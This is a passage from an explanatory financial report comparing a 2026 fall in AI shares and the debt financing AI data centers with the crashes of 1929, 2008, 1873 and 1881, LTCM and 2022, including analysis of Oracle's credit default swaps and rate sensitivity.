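Options are another substitute for borrowing. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a set price until a certain date. If a share costs $100, a call at $100 might cost $5. If the share rises to $110, the option is worth at least $10, double what the buyer paid. The buyer loses only the $5 if the share ends below $100. Dealers who sell calls usually buy some of the shares to protect themselves. When the price falls, they need fewer shares, so they sell some, which can add to the decline.

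Hedge funds borrow far more than individual investors do. They had $13 trillion of gross assets against roughly $4 trillion of net assets, according to Mark. Their leverage was the highest since the data began in 2013, according to the Federal Reserve's report, as cited by 第一财经. A few funds did most of this borrowing. Much of it paid for government bonds and interest-rate trades, so adding the whole sum to margin debt would exaggerate the similarity to 1929. But losses on bonds can force a fund to sell shares, and the 2% figure doesn't measure this risk.

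### Investment trusts and the price of enthusiasm

In the late 1920s, many people bought shares through investment trusts, companies whose main business was owning other companies' shares. These trusts were closed-end, so investors could sell their shares to someone else but could not require the trust to buy them back. A trust's share price could therefore differ from the value of what it owned.

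Many trusts also borrowed. Suppose a trust bought $100 of shares using $50 it had raised from bonds and preferred shares, whose holders get paid first. If its holdings fall 30%, the $50 that belongs to ordinary shareholders shrinks to $20, a loss of 60%. If a second trust with the same structure owns only ordinary shares in the first, its $100 of holdings is now worth $40, less than the $50 it owes, so a 30% fall in the market has wiped out its ordinary shareholders.

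Goldman Sachs built a pyramid of trusts. It launched the Goldman Sachs Trading Corporation in December 1928, and that trust sponsored a second, Shenandoah, the next summer. Shenandoah then sponsored a third, Blue Ridge. The public had bought shares in the first trust at $104, and in 1932 they sold for less than $2.

De Long and Shleifer (1991), in *The Stock Market Bubble of 1929*, used closed-end investment trusts to test whether the whole market was too expensive. Economists usually have to estimate a company's value from the profits they expect it to make. A trust's holdings had market prices, so De Long and Shleifer could compare the price of the trust's shares with the value of what it owned. In the third quarter of 1929, the typical trust in their sample sold for nearly 50% more than its holdings were worth, whereas closed-end funds normally sell for somewhat less than their holdings.

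Managers would have needed extraordinary skill to justify the prices buyers paid for the trusts. If ordinary shares return 8% a year, a manager must earn 12% a year forever to make $100 of shares worth $150. De Long and Shleifer inferred that the same excessive optimism had raised ordinary share prices too, and estimated that the main US index was at least 30% too high in late summer. This inference is the weaker part of their argument because people who bought trusts may have been more naive than other investors.

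The 2026 market had no such widespread premium on record. In recent years, closed-end funds that own listed American shares have generally traded slightly below the value of their holdings. One exception was Destiny Tech100, a small fund with stakes in private companies such as SpaceX. In April 2024, the fund's shares briefly traded at about twenty times the value of its holdings. The public then had few other ways to invest in SpaceX, so scarcity probably explains part of the premium.

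### Were shares too expensive in 1929?

Not all economists accept that stocks were overvalued in 1929. In *The 1929 Stock Market*, McGrattan and Prescott (2004) defended Irving Fisher, the Yale economist who had said shortly before the crash that shares stood on a "permanently high plateau". They estimated the value of American companies' capital, including intangible capital such as patents, know-how and well-run organizations. The market's peak value was about 19 times after-tax profits, and they judged that at least 21 times would have been justified.

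Companies did not record most intangible capital, so McGrattan and Prescott inferred it from profits. They estimated how much of each year's profit the factories and equipment should have produced and attributed the rest to intangibles. This method overstates intangible capital if the profits of 1929 were a temporary peak. Defenders of AI shares make a similar assumption that profits will last when they point to low forward price-earnings ratios.

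White (1990), in *The Stock Market Boom and Crash of 1929 Revisited*, thought new industries had made shares unusually hard to value. Electric utilities were growing fast and reorganizing into large holding companies. The Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which investors saw much as they later saw Nvidia, rose from 85 to 420 during 1928 without ever having paid a dividend. Because these companies had so little history, investors could disagree widely about what they would eventually earn. White found that share prices and dividends rose together until early 1928, when prices began to rise much faster than dividends.

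White also doubted that easy credit had caused the boom. If lenders had been pushing loans on investors, the interest rate on broker loans should have fallen, but it rose well above other rates. Investors' demand for loans was drawing money into the market, including spare cash lent by industrial companies. By this account, margin debt made the market more fragile but was not the reason prices had risen.

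Electricity and radio fulfilled most of what their enthusiasts had promised, but RCA's shares still lost about 97% of their value by 1932. However much of that loss was due to the Depression, 1929 makes Mark's question about a real revolution at the wrong price a fair one. The valuation parallel is also strong, because CAPE was higher in October 2026 than in September 1929.

### How a crash became an 86% loss

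The crash of 1929 and the Depression were separate events, although the first contributed to the second. By 13 November 1929, the Dow had fallen 48% from its peak. By April 1930 it had risen by almost half, regaining about 52% of the lost points. It then fell 86% from its April high by July 1932.

The authorities handled the crash itself fairly well. Companies and out-of-town banks pulled more than $2 billion out of broker loans in late October 1929, which could have forced investors to sell many more shares. New York banks replaced about half the money, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supplied them with cash, and no large New York bank failed.

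The response to the bank failures that began in late 1930 was far worse. Deposits were uninsured, so anyone who suspected a bank was in trouble had good reason to withdraw money before others did. Banks met the withdrawals by calling in loans and selling bonds, which lowered bond prices and weakened other banks. About 9,000 banks failed between 1930 and 1933. Friedman and Schwartz (1963), in *A Monetary History of the United States*, calculated that the money supply fell by about a third and blamed the Federal Reserve for allowing it.

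Consumer prices fell by about a quarter, so borrowers had to sell about a third more goods to repay each dollar of debt. American companies as a whole lost money in 1932, and roughly a quarter of workers were unemployed.

The gold standard limited how the Federal Reserve could respond, because the Fed had promised to exchange dollars for gold at a fixed price. When Britain abandoned gold in September 1931, investors feared that the United States would follow, and they rushed to exchange their dollars for gold. In October, the New York Fed raised its lending rate from 1.5% to 3.5% within two weeks to keep gold in the country. More than 500 banks failed that month. Countries that left the gold standard early generally recovered sooner, which supports the view that the gold standard prolonged the slump.

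The stock-market crash still did some of the damage. Romer (1990) argued in *The Great Crash and the Onset of the Great Depression* that wild swings in share prices made households unsure of their future incomes, so they put off buying cars and other expensive goods. But share prices fell 34% in 1987 without a recession, so a crash alone need not cause a depression.

### What could the authorities do in 2026?

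The federal government now insures bank deposits up to $250,000 per depositor at each bank, which removes most people's reason to join a bank run, but large business deposits often exceed the limit. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank, where most deposits were uninsured, withdrew $42 billion in one day in March 2023, and the bank failed. Regulators then protected all its depositors, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks emergency loans.

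The dollar's value no longer depends on gold, so the Federal Reserve can create as much money as is needed in a panic. In 2008 and 2020 it also lent to financial firms other than banks. For most of the trading day, American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%. If it falls 20%, they close until the next day. The Dow's falls of about 13% and 12% on 28 and 29 October 1929 would have triggered at least one halt each day. The worst days of November 2026 did not come close to the 7% threshold. A halt gives investors time to find cash and check rumors, but it does not reduce what they owe.

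Inflation could make a rescue harder. In 1929 consumer prices were stable, so the Federal Reserve could cut rates after the crash without worrying about inflation. In November 2026 JPMorgan expected three rate increases, according to Mark. A central bank can keep rates high while it lends to troubled firms or buys government bonds, as the Bank of England did in the 2022 pension-fund crisis. But rate cuts would be difficult to justify if prices were still rising fast.

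The US government also had less room to borrow in 2026 than in 1929. Its debt to outside investors was about 16% of annual output in 1929 and around 100% in 2026. In November, the ECB listed multi-year highs in government bond yields among its concerns. Market participants in a Federal Reserve survey that autumn thought cyberattacks and unsustainable government debt would have the worst consequences of the risks they named, according to Yicai (第一财经). Banks had near-record capital but also large unrealized losses on fixed-rate assets, which would grow if long-term rates rose further. Corporate borrowing for AI could also cause bank losses.

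*The AI Collapse Is Here* (Waters, 2026) reports that the ten-year Treasury yield fell from 5.365% on 7 October to about 4.93% on 30 October, the day of Intel's collapse. If investors keep buying Treasury bonds when shares fall, the government can borrow more cheaply just when it needs to. Investors would be less likely to buy them in a selloff that began with doubts about the government's own debt.

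## Could AI debt cause a crisis like that of 2008?

AI debt could cause heavy losses and a sharp fall in investment, but a repeat of 2008 looked unlikely on the evidence available in early December 2026. The banks that failed in 2008 had bought mortgage securities with borrowed money that lenders could take back overnight. Most AI debt falls due years after it is issued, and its holders generally have more of their own money at stake. The weakest borrowers, especially Oracle, were those that had to keep raising money to finish projects they had started.

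### How mortgage losses became a banking crisis

In April 2008 the IMF estimated losses on American home loans and the securities built from them at about $565 billion. The dot-com crash had destroyed several trillion dollars of share value without bringing down a major bank. The mortgage losses did more harm because of who held the loans and securities and how the holders had paid for them.

The process began with securitization. A lender sold thousands of mortgages to a special-purpose company, which exists only to hold particular assets. That company raised the money to buy them by selling securities in slices, or tranches. The bottom tranche might absorb losses up to 5% of the mortgages' value, the middle tranche losses between 5% and 8%, and the top tranche anything beyond that. Rating agencies gave the top tranche their highest grade.

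Banks then pooled middle tranches from many deals into new securities, and most of these also got the best grade. If each mortgage pool loses 5%, the new securities lose nothing, but if each loses 8%, every middle tranche is worthless and so are the new securities. A small mistake about house prices could therefore wipe out a security that investors thought was almost as safe as a government bond.

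Banks paid for many of these securities with very short-term loans. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a bank sells a security and promises to buy it back, often the next day, for slightly more. The lender usually provides less than the security is worth, and the difference is called the haircut. With a 2% haircut, a bank that owns a $100 security can borrow $98. If the haircut rises to 20%, the bank must find another $18 at once.

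Gorton and Metrick (2012), in *Securitized Banking and the Run on Repo*, found that the average haircut on several kinds of securitized debt rose from about zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. They called this a bank run because lenders who raise the haircut from zero to 50% withdraw half their money, as depositors do when they pull their savings from a bank.

Their haircuts came from one part of the repo market. *Sizing Up Repo* (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Orlov, 2014) found that money-market funds and securities lenders had made few repo loans against such securities. Asset-backed commercial paper, another kind of short-term borrowing, shrank much more. The two papers differ on which market mattered most, but in both accounts the lenders could withdraw their money within days or weeks.

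The banks had little capital to absorb losses. At the end of 2007, Lehman Brothers had about $31 of assets for each dollar of shareholders' money, so a fall of just over 3% in their value would have wiped out its shareholders.

Such thin capital also forces banks to sell when prices fall. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and $4 of capital, and borrows the rest. If the assets lose 1%, the bank has $99 of assets and $3 of capital. To get back to its original 25 to 1 ratio of assets to capital, it must shrink its assets to $75, so it sells $24 of them. When many banks do this at once, prices fall further, and banks that never bought a bad mortgage lose money too.

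Some of the debt had been kept off banks' balance sheets. In December 2007 Citigroup took $49 billion of assets from separate investment vehicles onto its own balance sheet after the vehicles lost their short-term funding. Nine months later Lehman failed, investors pulled money out of money-market funds, and companies with no connection to housing struggled to borrow.

### How a data center gets its money

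Large cloud companies pay for data centers first with cash from their own business. Alphabet's operations produced roughly $42 billion in cash between July and September 2026, about $9 billion less than the company spent on property and equipment. Alphabet had to cover the gap with savings, borrowing or new shares.

*The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*, a Wall Street Journal article (Lang and Uberti, 2026), reports that for most of the year worries about AI debt had centered on smaller companies, and the giants' profits had calmed investors each time. But in the last week of October, the giants' own results worried investors.

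The simplest way to fill the gap is to sell bonds, which the whole company promises to repay. Borrowers had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing by October 2026, about five times the total for 2023, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Such debt made up about 31% of the year's investment-grade bond sales by companies outside finance, up from less than 6% in 2023. Investment-grade bonds are those a rating agency considers fairly unlikely to default, and lower-rated bonds are called junk. The Federal Reserve put the public AI debt outstanding at more than $1.1 trillion.

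A company can also have another company borrow for it. In October 2025, Meta and the investment firm Blue Owl Capital set up a special-purpose company to build Hyperion, a data center in Louisiana. This company, owned 80% by Blue Owl's funds and 20% by Meta, borrowed about $27 billion. Meta rents the site under a lease that it can end after four years. If it leaves during the first 16 years, it guarantees that the site will be worth at least a set amount. The special-purpose company owes the debt, but lenders rely mainly on Meta to be repaid.

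Developers do something similar when they borrow to build a data center for a tenant that has already signed a lease. Part of the money comes from private credit funds, which pool investors' money to make loans that rarely trade in public. Smaller cloud companies also borrow against their chips and customer contracts.

| Debt | Amount | Main source of repayment |
|---|---|---|
| Vantage data centers in Texas and Wisconsin, 2025 | $38 billion | Oracle's rent |
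| Meta bonds, October 2025 | $30 billion | Meta's whole business |
| Hyperion, Louisiana, 2025 | $27 billion | Meta's rent |
| Jupiter, New Mexico | $18 billion | Oracle's rent |
| CoreWeave loan secured on chips, 2024 | $7.5 billion | CoreWeave's customers |

These are some of the largest deals with public terms. By October 2026, individual projects had become much bigger, as Nvidia's $105 billion guarantee in Ohio shows.

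Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle had about $800 billion of debt on their books. They had also signed more than $1 trillion of leases that had not started, and a lease does not count as debt until it begins. In addition, they had more than $2 trillion of guarantees and contract commitments, including take-or-pay contracts, under which a buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered.

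The $3 trillion total overstates the danger. It adds up payments due over many years without discounting them, although at 6% interest, $100 due in ten years is worth only $56 today. It also includes guarantees, which cost nothing unless another company fails, and leases, which provide the use of a building in return for the payments. The Federal Reserve itself called the total "not directly comparable" with debt.

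High-yield bond funds, life insurers, private debt vehicles and business development companies (BDCs, funds that lend mostly to smaller businesses) hold the riskier slices of AI debt. According to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026), the largest American banks had close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI, but this includes loans to utilities and large technology firms as well as to data-center developers.

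Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, thought the complexity was itself a danger. He said in a speech on 16 November that the commitments outside balance sheets had grown faster than recorded debt and could magnify losses, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). Investors who can't tell which lenders will lose money may avoid all of them, as many did in 2008.

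### Oracle's credit default swaps

A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. Traders quote its yearly price in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. At 100 basis points, insuring $10 million of debt costs $100,000 a year.

Investors were already worried in early October. Long-term Oracle bonds yielded 8.4%, Meta's 7.5% and Alphabet's 6.9%, according to 卜. The price of an index of investment-grade technology bonds had fallen 9% in a year. Government bond yields had risen too, so these yields overstate the fear of default. Credit default swaps measure that fear more directly, and on 15 October *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that investors were buying swaps on the debt of Oracle and CoreWeave.

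Oracle's five-year credit default swaps cost about 300 basis points on 12 November, according to *AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026), a critique of the company's finances. *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026) reported record prices for both companies' swaps on 28 November. Oracle's reached 371 basis points on 1 December, nearly twice their level in the 2008 crisis, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 (*Oracle AI烧钱债务危机警报 CDS飙至历史高位*, 2026).

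On 4 December they rose to 384.87, another record. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*, a summary of a Reuters report, also put the yield on Oracle's 2031 bonds at 8.47%.

A swap price implies a rough probability of default:

yearly probability ≈ swap price ÷ (1 − share of the debt that lenders recover)

If lenders recover 40% of what they are owed after a default, as traders usually assume, a swap price of 3.85% implies a default probability of about 6.4% a year, or about 27% over five years. The true probability was probably lower, because sellers of swaps want extra pay for taking risk, and banks that lend to Oracle's landlords can buy the swaps to protect themselves, which raises the price.

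Still, Oracle had given lenders reasons to worry. It owed $125.3 billion and had another $288 billion of data-center leases that had not begun. In its latest reported quarter, it spent $28.5 billion on property and equipment, and its free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion. Management did not expect free cash flow to turn positive until the second half of fiscal 2028, which begins in December 2027.

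Oracle also relied heavily on one customer. Dubitsky calculated that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Oracle's $664 billion of contracted future revenue, or roughly $300 billion. On 4 December Oracle's shares fell 7.8% after reports that OpenAI had fallen nearly 20% short of its fourth-quarter revenue goal.

S&P cut Oracle's rating in July to BBB-, one notch above junk. Dubitsky thought that rating was six notches too high. Another cut could force some holders to sell, because many insurers and bond funds limit how much junk debt they hold. When Ford lost its investment-grade rating in 2020, it had about $36 billion of bonds outstanding, less than a third of Oracle's debt.

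The fear had not spread to most companies by late October. The Federal Reserve's November report, with data to 28 October, found that the extra yield on corporate bonds over government bonds was still below its long-term median, according to 第一财经. It had barely changed for investment-grade companies and had risen slightly for junk-rated ones. These figures predate November's steep falls in share prices.

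### How large was the debt?

At the end of 2007 Americans owed about $10.6 trillion on home mortgages, or 73% of the country's yearly output (GDP). Subprime mortgages, loans to people with weak credit records, came to about $1.3 trillion, or 9% of GDP. The $1.1 trillion of public AI debt in October 2026 was close to the subprime total in dollars, but only about 3.5% of GDP because the economy was much larger. Adding the full $3 trillion of leases, guarantees and contracts would bring the total to about 13%, but that counts some obligations twice.

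Construction spending supports a similar conclusion. Housing investment peaked at 6.6% of GDP in 2005, and Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that data-center investment had not yet reached half that level. But it was growing faster than housing had, according to The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026). Staff at the Bank of England had warned a year earlier that the damage from a fall in AI shares was likely to grow as companies borrowed more.

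The smaller size of AI debt is only partly reassuring. Subprime loans were also a small part of the mortgage market, and in March 2007 the chairman of the Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke, expected the damage to stay contained. The damage spread because of how banks had financed mortgage securities, so the lenders' funding matters more than the size of the debt.

### Could the lenders pull out?

Lenders to Lehman could ask for their money back the next morning, while investors in the Hyperion data center's bonds must wait until 2049 for the last repayment or sell to someone else. If the price of those bonds falls, the investors lose money, but the borrower doesn't have to repay anything early. Oracle likewise pays the same interest on its existing fixed-rate bonds when their price falls.

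Some of the funds that lend to AI projects let investors withdraw. By November, share prices of business development companies had fallen, investors were taking out more than they put in, and funds were limiting withdrawals. Those limits prevent hurried sales like those of 2008, but they also leave funds with less money for new loans, and investors who can't withdraw from one fund may rush to withdraw from another.

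AI companies were more vulnerable to lenders refusing new loans than to lenders suddenly demanding repayment of old ones. Oracle had to keep borrowing for at least another year to carry out its plans, and many developers take construction loans that they expect to replace with longer ones. In August, speakers in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* pointed out that AI companies were also competing with the US government for lenders.

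If lenders refused to lend more, companies would have to cancel or delay data centers. A collapse in telecommunications spending helped cause the 2001 recession, and these cuts could cause another, but they would not by themselves make banks run out of money.

### How much had the lenders borrowed?

Jupiter's $18 billion loan had reportedly traded at 90 cents on the dollar by mid-November, a loss of $1.8 billion for its lenders. A fund that had no debts and held only this loan would have lost 10% of its value, while a bank financed like Lehman that held only such loans would have lost three times its capital.

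No major lender in 2026 was known to be in Lehman's position. Securities dealers' borrowing was near its historical low relative to their capital, according to the Federal Reserve's *November 2025 Financial Stability Report Overview* (2025), and most banks had far more capital than the rules required. US law limits a BDC to about $2 of debt for each dollar of its investors' money, so even a BDC at that limit would have to lose about a third of the value of its assets before its investors were wiped out.

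Banks could probably survive even a large loss. A 20% loss on their nearly $1 trillion of AI exposure would be about $200 billion. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 stress test, a simulation of a severe recession, the largest banks lost about $550 billion and still met their minimum capital requirements. An AI bust could also cause other losses, so the comparison doesn't prove that banks would survive one.

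Banks also lend to the funds that lend to data centers. Suppose a fund buys $100 of loans with $50 from its investors and $50 borrowed from a bank. The loans must lose more than $50 before the bank loses anything. This protects the bank well against one bad project, but less well if every project in the fund depends on the same few tenants.

Life insurers were a bigger concern. They had borrowed heavily by their historical standards, and they held some of the riskiest AI debt. Policyholders usually can't withdraw their money as fast as repo lenders can, which gives insurers more time, but insurers still have to absorb the losses.

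### Chips as collateral

American house prices took six years to fall by about a quarter from their 2006 peak, whereas chips lose that much value through ordinary depreciation. In an opinion piece, *The Next Fannie Mae Is Made of GPUs*, Feeley (2026) argued that private credit funds were lending against collateral with too short a life, and that the government would end up with the risk. Investors had assumed that the government would rescue Fannie Mae, a mortgage company, and it did so in 2008.

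A lender can allow for fast depreciation by requiring quick repayment. Suppose it lends $70 against $100 of chips, and the borrower repays $14 a year for five years. If the chips lose 35% of their remaining value each year, the unpaid balance stays close to the value of the chips.

| End of year | Value of chips | Loan still owed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $65 | $56 |
| 2 | $42 | $42 |
| 3 | $27 | $28 |
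| 4 | $18 | $14 |

By comparison, someone five years into a 30-year mortgage at 6% still owes 93% of the loan. Chip loans can therefore be safer than mortgages if everything goes to plan. But if a better chip arrives and halves the value of the old ones in the first year, the lender is owed $56 against $50 of collateral. A general fall in demand for AI could do the same.

Data centers last longer than chips, but a building designed for AI is hard to use for anything else. Lenders to Hyperion, Vantage and Jupiter depend mostly on a tenant paying rent for many years. The tenant's finances therefore matter more than the building's resale value, and Meta's are much stronger than Oracle's.

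Some investors expected the government to step in. Hartnett, the Bank of America strategist, thought that long-term bonds from large technology companies might soon attract buyers because the industry had Washington's backing. Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked in August whether AI was becoming "another too big to fail". But no law obliges the government to repay Oracle's lenders, and political support for data centers was weakening by November.

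### Why price falls do more damage after a credit boom

*Leveraged Bubbles* (Jordà, Schularick and Taylor, 2015) studied bubbles in shares and housing in 17 countries since 1870. It counted an episode as a bubble if inflation-adjusted prices rose far above their trend and later fell by more than 15% within three years. It then compared the recessions that followed, according to how fast bank lending had grown beforehand.

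Share bubbles without a credit boom did relatively little extra harm. When credit had grown quickly, recessions were deeper and recoveries slower, and housing bubbles financed by credit did the most damage. Losses on borrowed money harm the economy in two ways. Borrowers spend less so they can pay off their debts, and damaged banks cut lending to everyone else.

By this test, the United States in 2026 looked more like 2000 than 2007. Although AI borrowing was growing fast, the Federal Reserve found in May that household and business debt had continued to fall relative to GDP, to levels last seen in the early 2000s, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026). In the years before 2008, by contrast, household debt had climbed steeply.

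The test could miss part of the danger, however, because Jordà, Schularick and Taylor measured bank loans, while AI companies borrowed largely through bonds, private funds and leases. The Federal Reserve's broader debt ratio includes bonds and was still falling, which partly answers this objection, but the ratio leaves out leases that have not begun.

### The railway crashes of 1873 and 1881

Hartnett called AI the biggest bubble since the railways and compared it with two American railway booms. Between 1861 and 1872, railway shares tripled and the network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles. Capital spending peaked at about 5% of GDP. After the Franco-Prussian War, European investors took their money home, and the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed in 1873. About 115 railway companies went bankrupt over the next year.

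In the second boom, railway shares rose two and a half times between 1877 and 1881 and grew to 63% of the US stock market's value. Construction quadrupled in four years. The extra lines pushed freight rates down, and profits collapsed. A banking crisis followed, along with a recession that lasted until 1885.

AI debt resembles railway debt more than mortgage debt in one important way. Railway companies also borrowed to build something new long before they knew how much customers would pay for it, and they had to repay on fixed dates however much they earned. Brian Judge, writing on the New Zealand financial site interest.co.nz, pointed out that the railways changed the economy and their creditors lost their money anyway.

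Jay Cooke's failure also shows the risk of lending money before finding investors to take on the debt. His bank had advanced money to the Northern Pacific Railway and planned to recover it by selling the railway's bonds to the public. When investors stopped buying, the bank was left holding the loans. A bank in 2026 that arranges a data-center loan and can't sell it at a good price faces a milder version of the same problem. It has much more capital and can borrow from a central bank, which the United States didn't have in 1873 or 1881.

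Hartnett also listed differences between the AI and railway booms. He used a forecast that the large cloud companies' capital spending would reach only 3.5% to 4% of GDP in 2027. Chip prices were rising, whereas freight rates had fallen about 5% a year. But government bond yields were rising in 2026, while during both railway booms they had fallen, which made borrowing easier.

The comparison of chip prices with freight rates is doubtful. Railways earned money from freight rates, but data centers buy chips, so chip prices are more like the price of rails. The equivalent of a freight rate is the price customers pay for computing or for an AI model's answers. For answers of a given quality, that price fell very fast in the years to 2025. Rising chip prices were good for Nvidia's lenders but bad for Oracle's, because Oracle had to buy the chips.

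Hartnett thought each railway boom had ended with a credit scare, a sudden shortage of cash and a flight of foreign money. He saw early signs of all three in Oracle's swaps, the exchange rate between the Australian dollar and the yen, and French government bonds. Oracle's swaps did become much more expensive over the following two months. But two crashes are too few to show that such signs usually come before a crash.

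### The LTCM comparison

Bank of America's outlook for 2027 cited a different precedent, the near-failure of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) in 1998. At the start of that year, LTCM had about $125 billion of assets, backed by less than $5 billion of its investors' money. Most of its trades were bets that the prices of similar securities would move closer together. When Russia defaulted in August, investors rushed into the safest bonds and those prices moved apart.

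LTCM lost most of its capital in weeks. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a hurried sale of its positions would hurt everyone who held similar ones, so it brought the fund's main lenders together. Fourteen banks and brokers put in $3.6 billion in September and wound the fund down slowly. The S&P 500 reached a new record before the end of November.

This precedent fits the heavily indebted hedge funds of 2026 better than it fits the data centers. In both years, lenders knew how much they had lent a borrower but not everything else it owed. Barr had the same worry about AI finance.

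LTCM is a poor comparison for Oracle. Oracle's debt is about as large as LTCM's whole balance sheet was, but a few lenders asking for more collateral couldn't make Oracle fail in an afternoon. Oracle would be harder to rescue, though. A modest sum from the banks was enough for LTCM because its securities mostly kept their value for anyone who could hold them long enough. The owner of an empty data center gains nothing by waiting, because the chips lose value every month and only paying customers can cover the rent.

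## Was the fall driven by interest rates, as in 2022?

Interest rates were probably not the main cause of the AI selloff. In 2022 bond yields rose while share prices fell. In 2026 the ten-year Treasury yield reached its highest close of the year on 5 October, the S&P 500 set its record the next day, and then both fell. This suggests that investors were losing confidence in AI companies' future profits. High rates still hurt weaker AI companies by making it expensive to borrow.

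### How interest rates affect share prices

A share is a claim on future payments, and money due later is worth less than money today. If investors can earn 8% a year on something equally risky, $100 due in ten years is worth about $46 now. If that return rises to 9%, the $100 is worth about $42, a fall of 9%. The same change takes less than 1% off the value of $100 due in one year.

The constant-growth formula adds up an endless series of dividends that grow at a steady rate:

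price = next year's dividend ÷ (required return − growth rate)

The required return is what investors demand each year for owning the share, roughly the yield on government bonds plus something extra for risk. It has to be higher than the growth rate, or the sum would be infinite. For a dividend of $1, the formula gives these prices:

| Dividend growth | Price at a required return of 8% | Price at 9% | Change |
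|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $33.33 | $25.00 | −25% |
| 2% | $16.67 | $14.29 | −14% |

The faster-growing company loses more because more of its value comes from distant dividends.

Cutting expected growth from 5% to 4%, with the required return still at 8%, also lowers the price from $33.33 to $25. We therefore can't tell from a fall in share prices alone which of the two changed. Bonds can help, because a Treasury bond's payments are fixed regardless of any company's growth. Bond prices should fall too if rising rates are pushing shares down, but they can hold steady or rise if investors are becoming less confident about profits.

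### The 2022 bear market

US consumer prices rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates repeatedly that year, including four increases in a row of 0.75 percentage points each. The ten-year Treasury yield was about 1.6% on 3 January, when the S&P 500 peaked, and 3.9% on 12 October, when the index reached its low. Yields on inflation-protected bonds rose just as much, from below zero to about 1.6%.

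Technology shares fell furthest, as the formula would predict. The S&P 500 lost 25%, the Nasdaq Composite 36% and chip stocks 47%, according to Kadoa. Meta and Tesla each lost about 65% of their value during the calendar year. Energy shares rose by more than half because the war in Ukraine had raised the price of oil.

Analysts' profit forecasts for the S&P 500 were slightly higher at the October 2022 low than at the January peak. The forward price-earnings ratio fell from 21.4 to between 15 and 16, so the whole decline came from investors paying less for each dollar of expected profit. Some companies don't fit this account. Meta's shares, for example, fell about 25% in one day that October, after its revenue shrank and it announced plans to spend more on data centers and other projects.

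Bonds fell along with shares in 2022, though for most of the previous two decades they had tended to rise when shares fell. The main index of US investment-grade bonds lost 13%, its largest annual loss since it began in 1976, and the S&P 500 lost 18% including dividends. An investor with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds lost about 16%.

### Why yields rose in 2026

The ten-year Treasury yield had its lowest close of 2026, 3.961%, on 27 February, according to Dow Jones' *10-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.086%* (2026). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran the next day. By late March oil had risen 70%, and investors who had expected two rate cuts from the Federal Reserve now saw a 50% chance of an increase, according to J.P. Morgan figures quoted by Advisor Perspectives. The S&P 500 was then about 9% below its record. The shock behind that decline was more like the one in 2022 than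 anything that happened in October.

Shares recovered in the spring, but yields kept climbing. The ten-year Treasury yield rose more in the third quarter than in any other quarter this century, and on 1 October it reached 5.342%, its highest since early 2002, according to Reuters' *10 year US Treasury yield hits highest since 2002* (2026). US crude oil had risen 20% since the end of July, as Conlon and Bhaimiya (2026) reported on 7 October in CNBC's *10-year Treasury note yield hits highest level since 2002*.

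Inflation was milder than in 2022 and came mostly from energy. Consumer prices rose 3.7% in the year to September, or 2.6% without food and energy, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Yield Fell 22 Basis Points to 5.09%* (2026). In the year to September 2022, prices without food and energy rose 6.6%. Gasoline alone caused more than half of the September 2026 increase, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Treasury Par Yield Falls Nine Basis Points to 5.10%* (2026).

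The Federal Reserve also raised rates much less than in 2022. It raised its main rate in September, for the first time since 2023, and left it unchanged in October. The rate averaged 3.75% in September, up 0.12 points from August, according to EconoMonitor's *United States banking and economic data, September 2026* (2026). The increase was therefore probably a quarter point, made in the middle of the month. On 18 November, traders saw a 98% chance of another quarter-point increase on 9 December, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury Yields Mixed Ahead of Fed Minutes, Speeches* (2026).

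The Federal Reserve did so little that other forces must have driven much of the rise in long-term yields. *Bond yields are hovering near multi-year highs* (Revell, 2026) pointed to federal budget deficits, which require the government to sell more bonds. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) attributed most of the summer's rise to unexpectedly strong growth, to which AI construction had contributed heavily. If Yardeni is right, the AI boom helped push yields up, and doubts about the boom should push them down.

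### Do the dates fit?

Higher yields in the summer of 2026 hurt small companies more than the AI giants. Jonathan Krinsky of BTIG found that as long-term yields climbed, the Nasdaq-100 pulled steadily ahead of the Russell 2000, an index of small companies, MarketWatch reported on 2 October. Small companies tend to rely more on bank loans, whose interest rates adjust quickly. Michael Hartnett of Bank of America described the largest technology companies as immune to high rates.

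Yields fell in October, and the average S&P 500 stock began to outperform AI shares. It gained 4.4% in four weeks, while many AI shares fell. If high yields had been the AI companies' main problem, lower yields should have helped them too.

The table compares changes in the ten-year yield with changes in share prices over the same days.

| Period | Change in yield, in percentage points | Change in share prices |
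|---|---|---|
| 3 January to 12 October 2022 | +2.3 | S&P 500 −25% |
| 9 to 16 October 2026 | −0.15 | Nasdaq-100 −5.5% |
| 22 October 2026 | −0.19 | Nasdaq Composite −2.6% |
| 30 October 2026 | −0.06 | S&P 500 −1.8% |
| 5 to 13 November 2026 | About +0.3 | S&P 500 about +3% |
| 13 to 20 November 2026 | −0.23 | S&P 500 about −9% |

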